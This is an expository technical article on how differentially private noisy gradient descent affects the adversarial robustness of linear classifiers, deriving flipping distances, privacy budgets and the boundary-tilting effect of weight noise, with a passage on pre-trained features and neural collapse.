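# Differential privacy and adversarial robustness in linear classifiers trained with noisy gradient descent

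## Linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations and private gradient descent

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much a computation's output can reveal about any one person's record in the data. In machine learning, engineers usually meet it by adding random noise during training. Adversarial robustness is how much someone must alter an input to change the trained model's prediction. For ordinary image classifiers, a very small alteration can be enough. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) cites a network whose accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, drops from 76.13% to zero when an attacker changes each pixel by 4/255 of its range.

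A hospital or a bank may want a classifier that both protects its training data and resists attacks. But the noise that protects the data may make the classifier easier to fool, because it stays in the finished model, where it has nothing to do with the task and gives an attacker something extra to exploit. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a higher loss under attack for small neural networks trained with such noise. Bu and Zhang, however, report private models that withstand attacks better than their non-private counterparts, so the effect must depend on details. Linear classifiers are useful for studying those details because the smallest successful attack on them has an exact formula.

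### The distance to a flipped prediction

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes, +1 or −1, by the sign of the score w·x + b. The input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values or test results. The weight vector w holds one weight for each number, and the intercept b shifts the score. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when d = 2 and a hyperplane in general. Learning theorists also call this classifier a halfspace.

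An adversarial perturbation v turns x into x + v and the score into w·x + b + w·v. To flip the prediction, the attacker needs w·v to cancel the original score, so |w·v| must reach |w·x + b|. How large v has to be depends on how one measures size. In the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the effect of v: |w·v| ≤ ‖w‖2 ‖v‖2. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has length

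r2 = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖2.

The attacker achieves it by moving x straight towards the boundary, along the direction of w.

The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any single coordinate, which suits an attacker who can alter every pixel a little. Here Hölder's inequality gives |w·v| ≤ ‖w‖1 ‖v‖∞, where ‖w‖1 is the sum of the absolute weights, and so

r∞ = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖1.

The best attack now shifts every coordinate by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give both formulas in *DeepFool* and use them to attack deep networks. They replace the network with a linear approximation around the current input, take the step the formula gives, and repeat. The formulas only bring the input onto the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

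For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input x = (2, 1), the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the classifier predicts +1. Since ‖w‖2 = 5, the ℓ2 flipping distance is r2 = 1, and the perturbation (−0.6, −0.8) moves the input to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero. Since ‖w‖1 = 7, the ℓ∞ flipping distance is r∞ = 5/7, or about 0.71. The ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts 0.71 from both coordinates. Its ℓ2 length is 1.01, slightly more than the ℓ2 perturbation's length of 1, but its largest coordinate change is 0.71 instead of 0.8.

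The choice of norm hardly matters with two coordinates but matters a great deal with many, because ‖w‖1 can be as large as √d ‖w‖2, which happens when all the weights have the same size. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d = 784 and √d = 28, so an attacker who can change every pixel may need to change each one by only 1/28 of the ℓ2 flipping distance.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive constant changes neither distance, because the boundary does not move. In the example, w = (30, 40) and b = −50 give a score of 50 and a norm of 50, so r2 is still 1. Many quantities that researchers report do change with scale, including the size of the weights, the model's apparent confidence and most training losses. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* attributes part of the extra vulnerability to the growth of the parameters' norm under noise. In a linear classifier, however, a larger norm shortens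 the flipping distance only when ‖w‖2 grows faster than the score, as it can when noise adds length to w in directions that carry no information about the class.

Robust accuracy at perturbation size r is the share of test points that the classifier labels correctly and whose flipping distance exceeds r. For a linear classifier, one can compute it exactly without running an attack.

### What differential privacy guarantees

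Privacy concerns a change to the training set and not to the input. Call two datasets neighbours if one contains a single example that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. A randomized training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible models,

P[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this definition and recommend a δ below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Together ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller budgets give stronger privacy. Leaving δ aside, the presence of one person's record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7 at ε = 1. Budgets in practice are often larger. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, note that private training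 needed an ε of about 8 to pass 80% accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, which raises the maximum factor to e^8, or roughly 3,000.

For Gaussian noise another version of the definition is more convenient. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which has a single parameter ρ. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q lie, with densities p and q and an adjustable order α > 1:

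D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln ∫ p^α q^(1−α).

An algorithm satisfies ρ-zCDP if D_α(A(D)‖A(D′)) ≤ ρα for all neighbours and every α. The bound looks odd until one tries it on two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart. Their divergence is exactly αΔ²/(2σ²). So if the exact answer to a computation moves by at most Δ between neighbouring datasets, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate gives ρ-zCDP with

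ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, state the result in this form for vectors. They also state that a sequence of steps with budgets ρ1, ρ2 and so on satisfies zCDP with a budget equal to their sum, even if each step depends on the results of earlier ones. This rule makes zCDP useful for training. Post-processing the output does not weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it does not use the data again.

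To return to ε and δ, consider the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier the observed output is under D than under D′. Under ρ-zCDP the loss exceeds ρ + λ with probability at most e^(−λ²/(4ρ)). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻⁵, a budget of ρ = 0.02 corresponds to ε ≈ 1, and ρ = 0.5 to ε ≈ 5.3. An ε of 5.3 allows a likelihood ratio of about 200 (e^5.3), but ratios that large are rare. When all the protection comes from Gaussian noise, an attacker guessing whether a given record was in the data must, at worst, distinguish two normal distributions whose means are √(2ρ) standard deviations apart. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guess is right 54% of the time at ρ = 0.02 and 69% at ρ = 0.5.

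Papers define neighbouring datasets differently. Abadi and colleagues add or remove one example, which is the convention here, while Bun and Steinke replace one example with another. Replacement can move a sum of vectors twice as far, so the same noise yields a ρ four times as large. Comparing privacy budgets across papers therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

### One step of noisy gradient descent

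Gradient descent fits a classifier by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers the training loss. For a linear classifier with the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), where y is the correct label, the gradient of one example with respect to the weights w is −y·s·x. The factor s lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the classifier gets the example badly wrong. Each step therefore adds rescaled copies of the training inputs to the weights. If training starts from zero weights, without noise, and only one patient in the data has a nonzero value for some rare gene, the weight on that gene ends up nonzero if that patient was in the training set and zero if not.

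Noisy gradient descent hides such traces. Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD, the version now in general use, which works on random batches of examples. In the full-batch version, each step uses all n examples and runs as follows.

1. Clip. Compute the gradient g of each example, covering both the weights and the intercept. If its ℓ2 length exceeds the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
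2. Sum. Add up the n clipped gradients. Adding or removing one example now moves the sum by at most C, however unusual the example.
3. Add noise. Draw an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ for every coordinate and add it to the sum.
4. Update. Divide the noisy sum by n, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the current weights and intercept.

The sum moves by at most Δ = C, so one step costs C²/(2σ²) in zCDP. After T steps the total is ρ = TC²/(2σ²). Fixing ρ in advance and solving for the noise gives

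σ = C√(T/(2ρ)).

The noise at each step thus grows with the square root of the number of steps. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, training for 100 steps requires σ = 10, and training for 10,000 steps requires σ = 100. Tightening the budget to ρ = 0.02 multiplies both values of σ by five. The effect of this noise on an update depends on n, because the update divides it by n. With σ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the noise in a single step is 0.001 per coordinate. In 784 dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about 0.028, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.

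*Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026) analyses full-batch private training of a linear regression model and sets the noise variance in proportion to C²T ln(1/δ)/ε². This agrees with the formula for σ. For small ρ, ε is close to 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), and substituting this into that formula gives a variance of 2C²T ln(1/δ)/ε². Many papers, including that of Abadi and colleagues, use σ for the ratio of the noise to the clipping norm. Here that ratio is written σ/C and called the noise multiplier.

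Random batches allow less noise per step, because an example that is not in the batch cannot influence the step. If each example enters a batch with probability q, Abadi and colleagues show that a noise multiplier proportional to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε is enough, within a limited range of ε. In their example, 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, a multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ give ε ≈ 1.26. With the same multiplier, using every example at each step would give ρ = 312.5 and an ε above 400, which is too large to be a useful privacy guarantee. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of small batches, since each full-batch step also learns from a hundred times as many examples.

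The growth with √T is partly due to cautious accounting. Adding up the budgets protects the data even from someone who sees the model after every step, but developers often publish only the final model, as Modi and colleagues point out. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) reviews analyses of that case. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards at or above a fixed positive rate in every direction), the certifiable privacy loss levels off as training continues. Logistic regression with bounded inputs and a penalty on large weights has such a loss. The √T formula remains the safe default because it holds without any assumption about the loss.

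Recent work also examines how little noise DP-SGD can use. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that one shuffled pass over the data in M steps needs a noise multiplier of at least 1/√(2 ln M), about 0.27 for 1,000 steps; with less noise, a worst-case attacker can guess whether a record was in the data with at least 72% accuracy. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) covers a scheme that assigns each record to one random step per pass. It gives a one-line formula for a sufficient multiplier, and an exact calculation that allows 13.0% to 20.2% less noise in the main experiments.

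In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, published in May 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues observe that many privacy proofs cover the noisy sum in the update step but ignore the division that follows. If the divisor is the true number of records, one extra record slightly changes the scale of the noise. An attacker who sees many coordinates can estimate that scale, so the leak grows with dimension. Their audits of four implementations, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, found more leakage than the stated guarantees allow. Dividing by a public constant chosen in advance, as Ertan and van Dijk do, fixes the problem. The n in the update step should be read as such a constant.

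### What the attacker knows

Differential privacy protects against an attacker who studies the model to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, while adversarial robustness concerns an attacker who has an input and wants the model to misclassify it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The standard assumption in private training is that the attacker knows a lot. Abadi and colleagues design their method against an adversary who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and may control all the training examples except the targeted record.

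Differential privacy makes it acceptable to publish the weights, so a fair test of robustness has to assume that the second attacker has them too. The noise was random during training, but it is now a fixed part of w and b, so it doesn't stop the attacker from computing r2 and r∞ exactly. Private training can therefore make a linear classifier harder to fool only by moving the decision boundary to a better place.

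### Noise in training and noise on inputs

A separate line of research uses differential privacy to defend against adversarial perturbations rather than to train models privately. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats a single image as the database and its pixels as the records, so neighbours are two images that differ by a small perturbation. Its system, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network at each prediction, so that the class scores satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to the pixels. It then averages the scores over many draws of the noise.

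The privacy inequality limits how far these averages can move when the image changes. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers the leading average by a factor of e^ε and raises a rival's by the same factor, apart from small terms in δ. So if the leading average exceeds e^(2ε) times the runner-up plus (1 + e^ε)δ, no perturbation of the permitted size can change the prediction. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a leading average of 0.8 and a runner-up of 0.2 meet this condition, since the threshold is about 0.57. Certifying a prediction takes computing time, and Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 noise draws for each one.

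Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, turned the analogy into a formal equivalence. Written with the Rényi divergence, the definitions of a private algorithm and a robust randomized classifier both become the same requirement that nearby inputs produce similar output distributions. The result is correct, but it holds only when "nearby" means the same thing in both definitions. A classifier whose predictions are stable under small changes to an image can still have memorized its training set. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure does not protect the training data, and that private training does not necessarily produce a model with their certificate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent treatment of deep learning theory, makes the same distinction by treating the image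 itself as the database.

Adding symmetric Gaussian noise to a linear classifier's input and taking the majority prediction over many draws gives the original prediction, because the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. The decision boundary, r2 and r∞ therefore do not change. Private training instead adds noise to w and b, which moves the boundary, and no later averaging removes this noise.

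## How Gaussian noise in the weights brings the decision boundary closer

Let w0 be the weights that training would have reached without the privacy noise, and let ξ be the noise left in the weights at the end. The private classifier then has the weights

w = w0 + ξ, with ξ ~ N(0, τ²I).

Each of the d coordinates of ξ is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the weight noise. The effect of ξ on the flipping distance, r2 = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖2, follows from the definitions in a few lines. This derivation is not a published theorem, and its approximations are good when d is large.

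The noise adds ξ·x to the score. This term is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ‖x‖2, so the score keeps its mean but typically moves up or down by about τ‖x‖2. Noise in the intercept adds slightly to this movement, but the derivation omits it. The number of features matters only through the length of x, because the positive and negative terms in ξ·x largely cancel.

In the norm they do not cancel. Expanding the square gives

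‖w‖2² = ‖w0‖2² + 2 w0·ξ + ‖ξ‖2².

The middle term averages zero and is small next to the other two when d is large. The last term is a sum of d squares with mean dτ², and it stays close to that mean: for d = 10,000 its standard deviation is 1.4% of it. So the score stays roughly where it was while the norm grows, and

r2(w) ≈ r2(w0) / √(1 + dτ²/‖w0‖2²).

In the earlier example, w0 = (3, 4), b = −5, and the input (2, 1) has a score of 5 and a flipping distance of 1. If every input also has 10,000 features that are always zero, and noise with τ = 0.1 is added to all the weights, the score fluctuates by only 0.1 · √5 ≈ 0.22, which is too little to change the prediction. But the noise vector has a length of about 10, which raises ‖w‖2 from 5 to √125 ≈ 11.2 and reduces the flipping distance to 0.45. The smallest change that flips the prediction now shifts the first two coordinates by only −0.12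 and −0.16, while shifts of around 0.004 in each of the 10,000 added features account for four fifths of the change in the score.

Scaling w0 and b by the same factor to bring the weight norm to 11.2 would have left the flipping distance at 1. The noise shortens that distance because it increases the norm without increasing the score.

Geometrically, the noise tilts the boundary. The shrinkage factor 1/√(1 + dτ²/‖w0‖2²) is the cosine of the angle between w and w0, which is about 63° in the example. Tanay and Griffin (2016) show in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that tilting a linear classifier's boundary by any angle below 90° along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no classifications. If the data vary slightly in that direction, few classifications change. In their example, the data vary a million times less along the tilt direction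 than across it, and turning the boundary from 9° to 81° reclassifies 0.2% of the points. Because flipping distances scale with the cosine of the angle, the same turn shrinks them to about 16% of their former size. Tanay and Griffin attribute such tilts to overfitting and recommend more regularization. Privacy noise produces them by chance, since a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to w0 and, if the data fill few dimensions, to the data as well.

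### What the privacy budget implies

The weight noise depends on the training run. Each full-batch update multiplies noise of standard deviation σ by η/n, so the weights pick up noise of standard deviation ησ/n per step. Independent noise adds up in variance. After T steps, as long as later gradients do not correct earlier noise, τ = ησ√T/n. Substituting σ = C√(T/(2ρ)) gives

τ = ηCT / (n√(2ρ)).

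For w0, average the clipped gradients over all examples and all steps, and let a be the length of that average vector divided by C. It lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the examples agree on which way the weights should move, and it falls to about 1/√n when the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Starting from zero, T steps produce weights of length

‖w0‖2 = aηCT.

In the ratio of the two, the learning rate, the clipping norm and the number of steps all cancel. The shrinkage factor becomes

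1/√(1 + d/(2ρn²a²)),

or, for small ε, about

1/√(1 + 2d ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²a²)).

With n = 10,000, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a = 0.1, the factor is about 0.99 for 1,000 features, 0.55 for 100,000 and 0.20 for 1,000,000. The noise vector is as long as w0 at about 43,000 features. The table varies one setting at a time.

| Setting (δ = 10⁻⁵) | d = 1,000 | d = 10,000 | d = 100,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
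| n = 10,000, ε = 1, a = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| n = 100,000, ε = 1, a = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| n = 10,000, ε ≈ 5.3, a = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| n = 10,000, ε = 1, a = 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The loss of flipping distance depends on the first power of the dimension d and on the squares of n, ε and a. Doubling the number of examples therefore allows four times as many features for the same loss, as does doubling ε while it is small. The dependence on δ is weak. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ has the same effect as doubling d. The quantity a matters as much as n, but a developer cannot look up its value in advance.

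Lowering the clipping norm C reduces the noise, but it also shortens clipped gradients by the same factor, so C cancels. *Analyzing and Optimizing Perturbation of DP-SGD Geometrically* (Duan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example. The gradient (1, √3) has length 2. With C = 2 it is unchanged, and the added noise is (0.3, 0.15). With C = 1 both the gradient and the noise are half as long, so the noisy gradient points in the same direction, at 0.97 radians instead of the correct 1.05. The paper concludes that tuning the clipping norm cannot correct the direction, which is true for gradients longer than C. If all the gradients are much shorter than C, however, lowering C reduces the noise without changing the gradients, which increases a in the formula. Clipping can also change the direction of w0, for better or worse, when it shortens some examples' gradients more than others'.

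The formula bears on an old dispute about whether high dimension makes linear classifiers easy to fool. The usual argument is that many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the score. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score also grows with the number of features, so the ratio of the change to the score need not change. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the classifier on 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the side of the image, so the attack was no harder for a person to see.

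Privacy noise weakens this reply. With the privacy budget in the table's first row and the same a for both image sizes, the shrinkage factor is 0.99 at 784 pixels and 0.72 at 40,000. Enlarging the images adds no information about the digit, but each extra pixel adds another noisy weight.

### An attacker who changes every coordinate

For ℓ∞ attacks the relevant norm is ‖w‖1, and how much the noise increases it depends on the sizes of the individual weights in w0. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ has an average absolute value of √(2/π) · τ, so a weight that was zero before the noise adds about 0.8τ to ‖w‖1 on average. Noise on a weight much larger than τ in absolute value adds almost nothing on average, because it is as likely to shrink the weight as to enlarge it.

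Suppose first that w0 spreads its weight evenly, so that every coordinate has size ‖w0‖2/√d. The noise then matters once τ reaches that size, or √d · τ ≈ ‖w0‖2. This is the same threshold as for ℓ2 attacks, though r∞ shrinks a little later than r2. At the threshold, r∞ has fallen by 14% and r2 by 29%.

Suppose w0 has all its weight on one coordinate. Then ‖w0‖1 equals ‖w0‖2, while the noise adds about 0.8dτ. The threshold is roughly d · τ ≈ ‖w0‖2, so the classifier tolerates about √d times less weight noise. Having a few large weights instead of one changes the constant but not the dependence on d. For the budget in the table's first row, the following shares of the flipping distance remain.

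| | d = 1,000 | d = 100,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2, any w0 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| r∞, w0 evenly spread | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| r∞, w0 on one coordinate | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The effect in the last row is large because the concentrated classifier starts with a larger r∞. Without noise, its r∞ equals its r2, while the r∞ of the evenly spread classifier is √d times smaller than its r2. If both start with r2 = 1 and d = 100,000, the noise reduces r∞ from 1 to 0.0026 for the concentrated classifier and from 0.0032 to 0.0022 for the spread one. The noise thus removes nearly all of a sparse classifier's protection against ℓ∞ attacks. This could matter in medicine or credit scoring, where someone may prefer a model with a few large weights because it is easy to read.

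A dependence on d instead of √d also appears in the theory of small neural networks, where *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* derives an additional error under attack proportional to d√T times the noise per step. Likewise, in a linear classifier, an attacker who may change each coordinate by r can move the score by r‖ξ‖1 through the noise alone, which is about 0.8rdτ. For a given noise per step, τ grows with √T, so this shift also scales with d√T. Whether the prediction flips still depends on how large the score was before the attack, so a higher loss under attack does not by itself show that the flipping distance has shrunk.

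### Noise that later steps correct

The formula for τ assumes that noise simply accumulates. In directions that the data use, gradient descent pushes back: if the noise has made a weight too large, the next gradients tend to reduce it. Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, work out the exact distribution of the noisy weights for the squared loss when no gradient exceeds the clipping norm. Take a direction in which the inputs have a mean square of v. Each step multiplies the deviation already present by 1 − ηv and then adds fresh noise. After T steps the variance is that of a single step times

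(1 − (1 − ηv)^(2T)) / (1 − (1 − ηv)²).

With η = 0.1 and v = 0.5, this factor levels off at about 10, however long training lasts. As v approaches zero, the factor approaches T, the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the noise is therefore about ten times larger in a direction where the data have no component (v = 0) than in one where v = 0.5.

The logistic loss corrects noise in a similar way but more weakly, because its curvature is at most a quarter of that of the squared loss and shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. An example whose gradient stays above the clipping norm contributes no correction, because its clipped gradient no longer changes with the weights. The simple formula for τ is thus exact in unused directions and too pessimistic in the others. Since the correction works only where errors would reduce accuracy, it protects clean predictions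 much better than it protects the flipping distance.

Weight decay is an obvious remedy. It multiplies all the weights by 1 − ημ at every step, where μ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. It does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it does not use the data. In unused directions, the noise levels off at a standard deviation of about (σ/n)√(η/(2μ)) after on the order of 1/(ημ) steps.

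With decay, w0 also levels off, at a length of about aC/μ. The final weights then depend mainly on recent steps, but the privacy budget must cover every step. If the average gradient stays the same throughout, the ratio of noise to signal is lowest without decay, because weighting all steps equally best averages out independent noise. Over a long run, decay raises the ratio by a factor of about √(ημT/2). When ημT = 10, this factor is 2.2, and the shrinkage factor at 100,000 features drops from 0.55 to 0.28. Decay looks better under privacy analyses that cover only the final model, because the required σ then stops growing with T.

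In practice, the average gradient shrinks during training, because the factor s in the logistic gradient falls towards zero for every example the classifier gets right with confidence. The noise does not shrink, so late steps add as much noise as early ones but much less signal. As a result, a falls and the number of steps no longer cancels. Suppose that a is 0.1 after 100 steps and that the weights make no further progress. After 1,000 steps, a is 0.01, and the flipping distance for 1,000 features has fallen from 99% of its noise-free value to 55%. Stopping early helps, and so does lowering C as the gradients shrink. Some weight decay may also help by keeping the classifier from becoming so confident that its gradients vanish.

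### Accurate but easy to fool

A clean prediction survives as long as the fluctuation τ‖x‖2 is well below the size of the score. The flipping distance suffers as soon as √d · τ is comparable to ‖w0‖2. Dividing by ‖w0‖2, and taking the intercept to be small, the range in which the classifier stays accurate but loses its robustness is roughly

1/√d < τ/‖w0‖2 < r2(w0)/‖x‖2.

For the budget in the first row of the tables, τ/‖w0‖2 is 0.0048. If an input's noise-free flipping distance is 5% of its own length, its score lies about ten standard deviations from zero, so the noise is very unlikely to change the prediction, whatever the number of features d. With a million features, though, an attacker can flip the prediction by changing the input by only 1% of its length. A developer who checks only accuracy on clean test data will not notice this shorter flipping distance.

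The range can also be empty. Suppose one feature equals the label and all the others are random, each +1 or −1. The inputs then have length √d and the noise-free flipping distance is 1, so both ends of the range equal 1/√d, and accuracy and robustness deteriorate together. The two ends separate when the inputs are short compared with √d times their flipping distance, which happens when most features are zero or close to zero.

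Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, give the clearest evidence that accuracy can ignore such noise. Their theorem covers convex losses that depend on the weights only through the score, including the logistic loss. Let k be the rank of the data, meaning the number of dimensions that the training inputs span, and let C bound the length of every gradient. After enough steps, the average of the private weights over the whole run has an expected training loss that exceeds the minimum by at most

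C‖w*‖ √(1 + 2k ln(1/δ)) / (εn),

where ‖w*‖ is the length, within that span, of the best weights. The total number of features does not appear, whereas earlier bounds contained √d. The reason is that every gradient is a multiple of an input, so all the signal lies in the span of the inputs. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, and the part of it that falls in a k-dimensional span has an expected squared length of kσ², whatever d is. The rest never affects a prediction on the training data. Song and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to a factor depending on δ, so some dependence on the rank is unavoidable.

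They tested this with logistic regression on Cod-RNA, a dataset of RNA sequences with 59,535 training examples and 8 features, to which they added a constant ninth. They then appended features that were always zero, up to a total of 50,000, and trained with DP-SGD at ε ≈ 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Test accuracy stayed flat as they added features, but it fell when they used another kind of private noise, whose length follows a Gamma distribution and grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

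Song and colleagues measured accuracy rather than flipping distances, but their settings are enough to estimate how much the noise shortens those distances. They trained for about 2,380 steps with batches of 250, a noise multiplier of 0.63 and gradients of length at most 1. Nothing corrects the noise in the weights of the appended features, so its standard deviation reaches 0.63 · η · √2,380/250, or about 0.12η, by the end of training. At 50,000 features, the noise vector has a length of about 27η. The noise-free weights have a length of 2,380aη, so if a were close to 0.012, the noise would match them in length and cut r2 by about 30%. An average that small is plausible for a logistic model that already fits most of its data, though the published figures are not enough to confirm it. The noise would cut the flipping distance for ℓ∞ attacks by more, since only nine weights carry any signal.

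All this assumes that the attacker can change features that are zero in every genuine input. This is realistic for spam, where the sender can add words that no training message contained. A classifier trained without noise from zero weights ignores those words. A private one gives each of them a small random weight, and an attacker who has the published weights can pick the words that move the score toward "not spam". If the hospital's own software fills in a feature, the attacker may be unable to change it, in which case the noise in its weight is harmless.

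Ordinary neural networks have a similar weakness without any privacy noise. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie in a linear subspace. The gradients change only the part of the weights within the subspace, so the part outside it keeps its random starting values. If ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace, and ℓ is large enough compared with the number of hidden units, then with high probability some perturbation perpendicular to the subspace changes the predicted class. Its length is at most proportional to the network's output times √(d/ℓ), provided that a fixed share of the hidden units respond to the input and push towards the other class. When inputs have length √d and a fixed share of the dimensions lies outside the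 subspace, the perturbation is very small compared with the input.

Melamed and colleagues find that smaller starting weights, or a sufficiently strong penalty on large weights, make the networks more robust. Only part of this carries over to private training. A linear classifier can start from zero, so it needs no random starting weights. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, can gradually erase initial noise, but noisy gradient descent adds more at every step, so the noise settles at a constant level above zero.

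### Projecting the weights onto the data subspace

If all genuine inputs lie in a known subspace, there is a better remedy. Let P be the projection onto that subspace, and publish Pw instead of w. For an input inside the subspace, (Pw)·x equals w·x, so no clean prediction changes. The norm can only fall, because P removes the part of the noise that lies outside. If the subspace has k dimensions and contains w0, the shrinkage factor becomes

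1/√(1 + kτ²/‖w0‖2²).

With a million features, projecting the weights onto a subspace of 1,000 dimensions raises the value in the first row of the table from 0.20 to 0.99. Projecting every input before classifying it, instead of projecting the weights, gives the same scores.

The effect of projection on r∞ depends on the subspace. Just setting the weights of unused features to zero reduces ‖w‖1 and so can only increase r∞, but projecting onto a subspace that is not aligned with the coordinate axes can spread one large weight over many coordinates, which raises ‖w‖1 and can reduce r∞.

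Projection is post-processing, so it causes no privacy loss, but only if P does not depend on the private data. Dropping every feature that is zero throughout the training set violates this condition. In the earlier example of a rare gene that only one patient carries, the presence of that gene's weight in the published model would reveal that the patient was in the data. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* analyses linear models that receive a single draw of noise before training. For any two neighbouring datasets, the part of the weights outside the span of both datasets' inputs behaves identically and cancels from the privacy loss, so the noise in that part does not help hide the difference between the two datasets. But the span depends on who is in the data, so a training algorithm that has to protect every possible patient cannot use it to choose which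 directions to leave without noise.

The subspace therefore has to come from somewhere else. Sometimes the format of the data fixes it, as when certain pixels are always black or certain fields are always empty. Otherwise, a developer can estimate it from public data of the same kind. In *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and project the features before private training. Projecting first also keeps the noise out of the discarded directions, and it can raise a, because uninformative parts of the input no longer use up the clipping norm.

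Many real datasets lie close to a small subspace, though rarely exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, and that 153 do so for the 784-pixel digits of MNIST. Keeping only those components would shorten the noise vector by factors of about 3.8 and 2.3. It would also discard the remaining 5% of the variance, which may include directions that help tell the classes apart. Projection does not reduce the noise inside the subspace. If the data need 100,000 dimensions, the factor in the first row of the table is still 0.55, and improving it requires more examples, a larger privacy budget or more closely aligned gradients.

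## Noisy gradient descent on well-separated pre-trained features

Developers can train a network on public images, freeze all but its last layer, and fit that layer to the private data. The frozen layers turn each image into d numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. One person's image still affects only one feature vector, so the privacy accounting for noisy gradient descent does not change. In 2022, De and colleagues reached 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 by retraining only the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. An earlier private network trained from scratch had reached 67.0%.

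Wang and colleagues try to explain this result in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*. The usual worst-case bounds on private training get worse as √d, where d is the number of features, and a last layer often has hundreds or thousands of them. They argue that good pre-trained features place the classes so far apart that the noise rarely changes a prediction. The same theory shows how much of this robustness to noise is lost when an attacker can alter the features.

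### Neural collapse

If a network continues to train after it has fitted every training example, the features in its second-to-last layer settle into a simple pattern, which researchers call neural collapse. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, describe four parts of it:

- The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
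- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and point as far away from each other as possible.
- The weight vectors of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

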